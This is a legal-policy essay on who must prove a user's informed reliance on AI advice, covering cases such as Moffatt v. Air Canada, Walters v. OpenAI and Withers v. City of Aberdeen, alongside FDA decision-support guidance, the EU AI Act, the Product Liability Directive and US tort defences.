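The passenger therefore had to show reasonable reliance, but this took little evidence, and nobody asked what Moffatt knew about chatbots. The tribunal accepted Moffatt's statement that they would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, because it was consistent with their asking about reduced fares beforehand and pursuing the refund afterwards. Air Canada argued that the right information was on another page of its site. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.

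Missing evidence hurt the airline's case more. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract but never produced them, so it lost on that point. It also offered no evidence of the amount of the reduced fare. The tribunal inferred that this evidence would not have helped Air Canada, and used the $380 each way that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. It awarded $650.88 in damages.

The decision is weak authority. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The facts also suited the passenger unusually well, because an airline sets its own fares and its website is the obvious place to ask about them. A woman who asks a general-purpose chatbot about ibuprofen has better sources available, including the leaflet in the box, and a court might expect her to use one. If she forgot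 to mention her blood thinner, her claim might fail before that question arose, because the chatbot's answer was arguably correct for what she typed.

### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Nobody in *Walters v. OpenAI* claimed to have relied on anything, although people often discuss it alongside Moffatt's case. The radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation, but someone else had used the chatbot. A trial court in Georgia decided the case in May 2025.

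Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. Then he gave it a link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Riehl already knew something about the lawsuit, and within an hour and a half he had established that the summary was false.

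The law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, reports that the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that its fault met the stricter standard that applies to public figures, and that he had admitted he suffered no damage.

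Only the ground about the reader bears on reliance, and even there the court asked what the words meant to someone like Riehl, not whether he was right to act on them. Several facts supported the court's answer. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. He also did not believe the accusation.

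Because so many facts pointed the same way, the decision doesn't show whether the general warnings alone would have been enough. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if they were, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless, and concludes that such a weak case offers limited insight. Walters would have lost on the other two grounds even if Riehl had believed every word. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

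Riehl testified to his disbelief, but other courts would be wrong to treat a general warning as proof of disbelief, since people in Jones and colleagues' experiments often followed the chatbot despite reading one. A lawyer writing on Inforrm, a media-law blog, adds that it may become harder to assume that readers are sceptical as people come to trust AI more.

### What a disclaimer is worth

AI companies' terms of use can make users responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (June 2025), users were not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" and had to evaluate it for accuracy. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, users were not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them.

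A company can use such terms as evidence of what a reasonable user would have understood. The terms may also help it argue that the user agreed to bear the risk, a defence the company must prove. They help the company less against someone who never agreed to them, such as a patient whose doctor consulted the system.

Read literally, the terms would make it unreasonable to act on any answer without checking it elsewhere. Few people use chatbots that way, and the companies advertise them as a source of answers. A court might therefore give more weight to a warning about the specific problem, like the one Riehl got about the link, than to one that applies to every answer. Moffatt's case doesn't show how a court would weigh either kind, because the decision mentions no warning on the airline's chatbot.

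A German court gave disclaimers much less weight than the Georgia court did. Vetrugno (2026) recounts in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams. In its *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), the Munich regional court LG München I held that the overviews are Google's own content and that Google is directly liable for false claims in them. The court rejected the argument that people can look further and verify the claims, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found that a disclaimer telling users to check the information was not enough to protect Google, and that Google will appeal.

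The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court issued a temporary order under German law against repeating a false claim in summaries that anyone searching might see. It didn't have to decide whether a particular reader believed the claim or should have. The Georgia case involved one reader, who didn't believe the claim.

In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a similar claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but it did not decide what legal effect a disclaimer has. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools generated false statements that he had criminal convictions and had been accused of sexual assault. Google mentioned a disclaimer in a footnote to its brief, but its three arguments concerned damages, whether anyone had received the statements, and whether Google had the required degree of fault. At this stage the judge had to assume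 that Starbuck's allegations were true, including that a person who had used a Google AI tool told him they believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. If he can prove this, his case will include a reader who believed a false statement, which Walters's case did not.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pending lawsuit by a user who did rely on AI. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A court that hears his case may have to consider whether it was reasonable to believe that advice, a question the courts in Munich and Delaware did not have to consider.

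### What lawyers have to do

Professional rules are stricter than the law of misrepresentation. A lawyer who cites an invented case can't use the excuse that a sensible person might have believed the chatbot, because checking citations is part of the job.

In 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) set out lawyers' duties when using AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output as much as the tool and task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. They may also draw on other people's expertise. The opinion is guidance on the ABA's model rules, and each state has its own binding rules.

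New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from June 1. It permits lawyers and parties to prepare papers with AI and recommends that courts not require them to disclose its use. It also contains a model rule, which applies only where a court adopts it. Under this rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper "is expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". They must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

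People who sign the paper certify both that they did the review and that nothing in the paper is fabricated. A lawyer who carefully checks every citation but misses a fake one has done the review but still certified the contents falsely. The court may then sanction the lawyer, but doesn't have to.

### Error rates that nobody has published

The most detailed criticism of these duties comes from James Bryan Williams, who works for the New York Appellate Division in Rochester and is also at the University at Buffalo. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) reviews the rules, policies, reports and training materials that apply to AI in the state's justice system. He argues that they all call for what researchers call appropriate reliance, and that nobody can achieve it without evidence of how often a tool fails at a given legal task, how badly it fails, and how likely a reviewer is to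 notice.

The evidence lawyers would need to judge an AI tool's reliability mostly doesn't exist. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. The state bar association tells them to vet tools for reliability and accuracy, but concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Legal aid organisations, which serve people who can't afford a lawyer, are advised to track error rates themselves. Williams thinks this leaves the work to the people least equipped for it and makes every office repeat it from scratch.

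In one study, general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of queries about case law wrongly. In another, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Each study tested models that are now old on a single set of questions, so a lawyer can't tell from them how well today's version will summarise a long trial record. This makes it hard to safely use the option in Opinion 512 to check less after earlier testing. A lawyer who has found a tool good at summarising short documents may assume that it's just as good at drafting arguments from long ones.

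Some errors are also invisible to a reviewer. Anyone can look up a fake citation, but if the tool missed the decision that settles the question, nothing on the page shows that it's missing. Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't fulfill the duty here, even in principle, because finding the gap means redoing the work. That is slightly too strong, since a specialist may notice at once that a famous case is absent, and a separate search of a legal database takes less work than rewriting the brief. But both rely on knowledge from outside the draft, so he's right that a rule requiring lawyers to read the draft carefully doesn't deal with omissions.

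New York's model rule focuses on fabricated cases and statutes, which are the easiest errors to find. Williams describes a benchmark that tested whether software could find errors researchers had planted in legal briefs. The software reliably found cases that don't exist, but it did not reliably find wrong page references or real cases that the brief misdescribed. The system that found the most errors, 83% of them, flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

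For more than a decade, courts have accepted measured reliability for software that sorts documents in large lawsuits by whether they are relevant and should go to the other side. The set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can label a sample by hand and the parties can estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. A brief is harder to measure because it's a single document, its quality is partly a matter of opinion, and one invented case is a different sort of failure from missing 5% of a million emails.

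Williams also notes that New York's courts have set stricter AI rules for their own staff than for lawyers. Their interim policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research, because they may produce fabricated citations and analysis.

### The signature

Even before AI, anyone who signed a court paper in the United States was responsible for it, however they wrote it. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, signers certify that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". New York's order likewise presents its model rule as an application of existing duties. On this view, lawyers answer for mistakes they make with AI just as they do for any others.

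A published error rate would make little difference for invented cases anyway. If a tool fabricates 1% of its citations, independently of each other, a brief with 40 citations has about a 33% chance of containing at least one fake. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 4%. No lawyer should accept either risk when looking up 40 cases takes an afternoon. Williams agrees that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. His criticism applies to a lawyer's other judgments, such as whether the analysis is sound and whether anything is missing.

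Courts have also stopped accepting ignorance as an excuse. Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $3,000 and certify in every later filing in the case that she had verified the citations herself. The best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, dates from 2023. By mid-2026, a public database listed more than 2,200 such incidents.

### A verification policy that failed

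In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases generated by AI. On June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the two who had drafted the briefs $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from appearing in that district for two years.

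The lawyer who wrote the city's brief was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research software, but she didn't verify it. The judge also found that she knew the software was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Williams uses the case to show that procedure can't replace evidence, since the policy required verification but didn't specify how much the tool and task needed. The order supports a simpler explanation, that she checked nothing. She could have found the problem by looking up four case names, without knowing the software's error rate.

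The policy counted against her because the judge treated her disregard for it as a sign of bad faith. Such a policy is evidence that a firm's lawyers knew they should check, but not that they did. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes the same failure at another firm, in the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn*.

Her opponent practised alone and had no policy. She told the court that she hadn't known AI could invent cases. The judge didn't believe her, and held that she knew or should have known. She certainly knew after the hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, again without checking them.

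The other two lawyers, who were local counsel, hadn't used AI and didn't know their colleagues had. They let their signatures go on briefs they hadn't checked. They were disqualified too, and each had to pay $1,000. A signature can therefore make someone answer for relying on AI when they thought they were relying on a person.

The partner also pointed out that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct, even though the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for what another court had called "a stroke of pure luck". Under Rule 11, judges apply an objective standard to the inquiry the lawyer had made when she signed, so good faith isn't enough either. This is close to judging reliance by the choice rather than the outcome, except that the court requires a particular choice, which is to check.

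### People without lawyers

New York's model rule applies to "every attorney or party", so a tenant who uses a chatbot to draft her own answer to an eviction claim has the same duty as a law firm to understand the tool, review the paper and certify it. Rule 11 also covers people without lawyers.

Many people without lawyers have little choice about using AI. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that he also cites, a detector flagged about 1% as AI-written in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. AI can make an incoherent complaint clear enough for a judge to follow, but it can also cite a case that doesn't exist. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of what AI writes for them.

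People who share the same duty may face different consequences for breaching it. Rule 11's standard is what was reasonable under the circumstances, and judges choosing a sanction may consider whether the person had legal training. The model rule leaves sanctions to the court's discretion. Courts can still sanction clients and litigants. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* reports that in January 2026 a New York appeals court imposed monetary sanctions on a lawyer and a litigant over filings with 23 fabricated cases.

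The tenant can probably find out whether a case exists, since many decisions are free online. Without training, she would find it much harder to tell whether the case supports her argument or whether a later decision overruled it. A court that wanted her to meet the whole duty would have to give her some help with those checks.

### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Doctors don't sign a certificate that they checked an AI system's advice. In the United States, a patient who is harmed and sues generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonable doctor would have, and a jury may decide. Few such cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones.

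In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient was then harmed. The system recommended either standard care or something unusual, and the doctor either followed the advice or didn't. When the system recommended standard care, people judged doctors more favourably for following it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. At the time, this reassured hospitals that feared AI would lead to more lawsuits against their doctors.

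In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 people considered the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The figure was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 73% when the system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it.

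Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. In one version, 1% of the scans it passed as clear actually showed the disease. In another, half of the scans it flagged were false alarms. People given either figure tended to be more lenient with the radiologist. People more easily forgive someone for missing what a very accurate system also missed, or for overruling an alarm that is wrong half the time.

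The participants read a short scenario alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which might change the result. Both experiments also varied what the system advised and what the doctor did, but not what the doctor understood. A radiologist who overruled the system for a good reason would therefore appear much the same in these experiments as one who never looked at its output.

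If jurors do respond this way, radiologists have a reason to follow every alarm, even from a system they distrust, unless they can show the jury its error rate. That rate is hard to establish because it depends on the patients as well as the software. If a system catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of healthy scans, about half of its alarms are false when 5% of patients have a bleed, about 85% when 1% do, and about 18% when 20% do. A figure from the developer's trial could therefore make a radiologist look careless or blameless depending on where the trial took place, so a fair figure would have to come from the hospital's own records.

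## Rules that make developers and deployers answer for users' reliance

Software that reads scans for radiologists is a medical device under US law, so its developer answers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers of some other software that advises doctors can avoid device regulation, but only if doctors can see the reasons for the advice and judge them independently.

### What a doctor must be able to review

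Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains its four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and it must make its recommendations to a health care professional. Under the fourth criterion, it must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

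To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the developer tell doctors:

- what the product is for, including which professionals and which patients
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with enough about the data and study results for doctors to judge whether it suits their own patients
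- what is known and unknown about the patient in question, such as missing or unexpected data

The last item is probably the most useful for informed reliance, because a doctor can't learn from an error rate that a particular patient's medication list is blank. FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first so that doctors aren't overloaded. None of this is binding, and developers may use any other method that lets doctors review the AI's recommendations.

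Doctors who have this information may still use it badly. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. FDA recognises that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether a product meets the criterion. But at an online meeting in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that the agency had no specific recommendations on what the tests should measure, though it might ask for results if it doubted that a product qualified. A developer could therefore merely ask doctors whether the explanation was clear, although counting how many planted errors they catch would be much better evidence.

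Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight and blood pressure, but it does regulate one that predicts such a problem in the next 24 hours. It is also more lenient toward software that recommends care for chronic back pain than toward software that recommends care for back pain after an accident. Deoras added that some predictions about the next 24 hours may still qualify, so the result depends on how soon the doctor has to decide.

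FDA's reason is that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. The only evidence it cites is a 2004 conference paper, but the rule doesn't depend on the paper, because a doctor who has no time can't check the advice whether or not she is biased. Developers of software used under such time pressure may therefore have to show FDA that it is safe and effective before they can sell it.

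In 2026 FDA also relaxed its approach to software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to add options that no doctor should choose. The doctor's own review becomes more important, however, because a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking.

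According to Deoras, software built on a large language model can also qualify if it lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations well enough. Their review should be easier when an answer links to a clinical guideline than when the model only writes out its reasons, because the doctor can compare the guideline with the patient's record.

### Why advice to patients is treated differently

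Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third criterion, so FDA counts it as a device. One of FDA's examples of exempt software lets a professional enter several drug names and see known interactions. The same program made for patients would be a device. The law presumes that a pharmacist can review a warning about ibuprofen and rivaroxaban, but it doesn't presume this of the woman who takes them. The test depends on whether the user is a professional, regardless of what a particular patient knows.

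Patients get less protection than this suggests. FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for many low-risk apps. Whether something is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for, so a general-purpose chatbot not offered for medical purposes may answer the woman's question without being a device.

The fourth criterion likewise concerns what a product is intended to enable, not what a given doctor understood. The software would still qualify if a doctor closed every explanation unread and accepted every recommendation. If a patient later sued, the developer's compliance would be poor evidence that the doctor's reliance was informed. But it could count against the doctor, who would find it hard to blame the software for a limitation displayed beside the advice.

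### What the EU will require for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of decisions. It calls developers "providers", and its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, education, credit and asylum decisions, and many AI medical devices. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

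Under the text in RGPD's *Article 13*, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply clear, complete and correct instructions that cover how accurate the system is, what could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Williams found that lawyers mostly lack this kind of evidence about their tools. The Act doesn't require developers to give it to them, because its high-risk category covers some tools that judges use but not an ordinary law firm's research software.

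The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or stop it. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one.

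Awareness seems a weak safeguard, since it didn't protect the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a different objection, that the duty falls on the developer when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and its causes include their motivation and how the deployer organises their work. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a hospital from allowing staff only thirty seconds per case.

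Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that an overseer relied too much on a system may require knowing the right decision, which often nobody knows. If an official accepts 98 of 100 recommendations to refuse a visa, she may be biased or the recommendations may be good. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give developers something more specific to do than mention the problem.

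The Act partly closes the gap by giving deployers their own duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. Authority matters because a junior doctor who must follow a triage system can't oversee it, however well she understands it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that will affect them. The article sets no test for an overseer's competence, so a hospital could offer a certificate, a training record or the results of reliance drills as evidence.

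None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, largely because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

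### AI literacy at work

Article 4 of the Act is already in force and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The 2026 regulation replaced this requirement from 27 July. Developers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI on their behalf. They must take into account these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people on whom they will use them. Under the new text, developers and deployers don't have to guarantee that any one person reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

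An employer therefore has to show that it did something, such as running a course, but not that anyone learned from it. The European Union said it made the change partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Even under the old wording, employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, according to a Q&A from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reported that national authorities were due to begin enforcing Article 4 on 3 August 2026. The duty became weaker a week before that date.

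The loss may be small, because general AI literacy seems to be a poor guide to how well someone judges a particular piece of advice. A duty to reach a certain literacy score might have led to many certificates without improving many decisions. Article 26 will require something closer to competence in specific decisions, but only from people who oversee high-risk systems.

Employers also have an older and wider liability, in most legal systems, for careless mistakes that staff make at work. A hospital may therefore have to compensate a patient whose doctor negligently followed bad AI advice, whatever training it gave the doctor.

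The woman with back pain gains almost nothing from these parts of the Act. She isn't anyone's staff, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. For an ordinary chatbot, the developer's main duty to her is to make sure she knows she is dealing with an AI.

### Compensation for defective software in the EU

If she took the ibuprofen and bled, she would need a law that lets injured people claim compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and a substantial update can bring an older system under it.

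The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider its foreseeable uses. If the woman lived in an EU country, she could argue that a safe chatbot would have asked what else she takes, since people often leave things out when they describe a medical problem.

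Her difficulty is that the developer holds the records of how often its chatbot asks. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it has. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
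- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Hay and Spier showed how a court can draw an inference from a party's silence when both sides have the same evidence. The directive allows a similar inference when only the developer has the evidence. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the woman need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

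Disclosure won't help if nobody kept the evidence. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems may delete logs after six months in some cases, but the directive usually gives an injured person three years to sue. The rule on logs doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot, so the woman should save her conversation.

Causation would be difficult even with a perfect record. People on blood thinners sometimes bleed without taking a painkiller, and in the Danish study the risk was 1.79 times as high while they also took ibuprofen. If that ratio reflects the drug's true effect, then of every 179 bleeds among people taking both, about 100 would have happened anyway:

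share of bleeds due to ibuprofen = (1.79 − 1) ÷ 1.79 = 0.44

If a court requires causation to be more likely than not, 44% isn't enough on its own. For all such painkillers together, the ratio is 2.09 and the share would be 52%, which is just enough. Under the directive, the woman can avoid this arithmetic at first. Once she has proved the defect, the court presumes causation if her injury is typical of that defect, as a bleed would be if the defect was a failure to ask about blood thinners. The developer could then try to show that something else caused the bleed, such as an existing bleeding ulcer.

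The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property and data. It doesn't cover money lost by following a chatbot's investment advice. It also places liability mainly on the manufacturer, so a patient who blames a hospital for using the system badly has to rely on national law.

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had led to the AI system's output. But its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, because the Commission reasoned that AI made causation no harder to prove there. The withdrawal would therefore have made no difference to the woman.

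### Whether advice is a product

The developer's best defence under the new directive may be that its chatbot gave the user information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case, *VI v Krone*, under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

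American courts have taken much the same view of books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. It also suggested that the law might cover software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

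A chatbot's answer resembles both. Its words are information, but the developer designed the system that produced them, and that system, unlike a newspaper, can ask users what medicines they take. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the companion service Character.AI to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. Under that approach, the woman would have a stronger claim if she argued that the chatbot never asks about medicines than if she argued that one sentence was false. The EU's highest court has not yet settled how the new directive applies to such a case.

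### The warning that nobody gave

American product liability law also requires companies to warn of foreseeable dangers that aren't obvious, if a reasonable warning would have reduced the harm. An injured user generally has to show that the warning was missing or inadequate and that a proper one would have prevented the injury. The last point is hard to prove because it depends on what the user would have done with a proper warning.

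Many states apply the heeding presumption. The court presumes that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, and the company has to produce evidence that they wouldn't have. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), an asbestos case. Other courts have rejected it.

The presumption is doubtful as a description of human behaviour, because people in experiments often follow a chatbot's wrong answers despite a general notice that it makes mistakes. It is more plausible for a specific warning, such as one about rivaroxaban next to an answer about ibuprofen. The New Jersey court, however, based the rule mainly on public policy rather than on evidence about how people treat warnings. It wanted to give companies a reason to warn.

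If the chatbot gave no such warning, the woman could start with the presumption in her favor. The company would probably argue that another warning would have made no difference, because the card she carries already warned her about bleeding. She could reply that a card in a purse is easy to forget and that a question on the screen would have reminded her.

The presumption can also favour companies. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of US law, allows a seller who gives a warning to assume that people will read and heed it. But the *Restatement (Third)* (1998) doesn't accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. If a developer could easily have made its chatbot ask about other medicines, a notice telling users to consult a doctor might not be enough.

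Makers of prescription drugs usually have to warn the doctor instead of the patient. If courts treated AI systems for doctors the same way, an injured patient would have to show what the doctor would have done with a better warning.

### When the company must show what one user knew

A company can also argue that the user knew the danger and chose to accept it. This defence, assumption of risk, is the closest of these rules to a test of informed reliance. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the defendant must prove that this particular person knew of the risk and appreciated it, not just that a reasonable person would have.

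The chatbot's developer would therefore have to show that, when the woman took the tablet, she understood that ibuprofen could make someone on rivaroxaban bleed. Her card and anything a pharmacist had told her would help the developer's case. A box she ticked eight months earlier would be very weak evidence. If she had told the chatbot that she took rivaroxaban and was worried about bleeding, the log would show that she knew of the danger. But if the chatbot then assured her that the combination was safe, she could argue that this assurance stopped her from appreciating the danger.

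Many states have merged this defence into comparative fault, under which a court reduces the damages by the user's share of the blame. The company usually still has the burden of proof, but it can succeed by showing that the user was less careful than a reasonable person. That is easier to prove because it doesn't require evidence of what she was thinking.

What each side must show therefore depends partly on the claim she brings. If she sued for negligent misrepresentation, the claim the tribunal considered in Moffatt's case against Air Canada, she would have to show that she relied on the answer reasonably. If she sued over a missing warning, the company would generally have to show that she was careless or knew the danger.

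### Liability that a company can't disclaim

Some laws prevent companies from avoiding liability through their terms of use. Under the new EU directive, contract terms that exclude or limit its protection have no effect against the injured person. According to its preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract or notice to exclude its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A consumer also doesn't accept the risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a term meant to limit liability for negligence.

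Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the user was partly to blame.

Under all these laws, a company can still use a clear, specific warning as evidence, but the warning can't decide the case in advance.

### Evidence for what a company advertises

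A company may have to show that its AI works even if nobody was hurt. Under US advertising law, companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims about a product before making them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this to DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled without admitting this and agreed to pay $193,000. The final order, issued in early 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

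The FTC didn't have to show that any one customer had relied on the chatbot unwisely, because the case concerned what the company told everyone. The rule is limited because a company that makes no claim about accuracy has none to support. The rule also encourages companies to promise less in their advertisements, which could help users judge how far to trust a product.

States can also sue over misleading claims. In many states, an attorney general who sues for deception doesn't need to show that a particular person relied on the claim, so the case could end without a court deciding what any individual user understood.

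The table shows who has to produce evidence under each rule, and whether the evidence concerns users in general or one person.

| Rule | Who must show what | When | Users in general or one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Developer: the software lets doctors review the basis for its advice | If FDA questions the exemption | Users in general |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developer: the instructions and design enable deployers and overseers to understand, interpret and overrule the system | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Users in general |
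| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer: its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | During use, from the same dates | The people it assigns |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Developer and deployer: they took measures to support AI literacy | Now | Staff in general |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured person: defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions that the developer can rebut | After harm, for products from 9 December 2026 | Users in general for the defect, one person for damage and causation |
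| US duty to warn | User: the warning was missing or inadequate. In many states, company: the user would have ignored a better one | After harm | Users in general for the warning, one user for its effect |
| US assumption of risk | Company: the user knew and appreciated the danger | After harm | One user |
| US comparative fault | Company: the user was less careful than a reasonable person | After harm | One user |
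| US advertising law | Company: it has evidence for its claims | Before it advertises | Users in general |
| State suits for deception | State: the company misled consumers | After the claims | Users in general |

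## Arguments over who should bear the burden

Under present rules, who must produce evidence about a user's reliance depends on the claim, the product and the date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no jurisdiction has deliberately divided liability for AI among the many parties involved. This is true of most places but slightly unfair to the EU. Lawmakers who set out to assign the burden could put it on the user, the developer or the deployer, or divide it among them.

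### The user

The argument for the user has four premises:

1. The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions.
2. The user knows the facts of her own case.
3. She chooses whether to act on the advice.
4. If someone else had to show that she understood the advice, they would protect themselves by keeping it from her.

One view is that a user should be free to ask an AI whatever she likes, and that if she later wants someone else to pay for the result, she should have to show that she relied on the answer sensibly.

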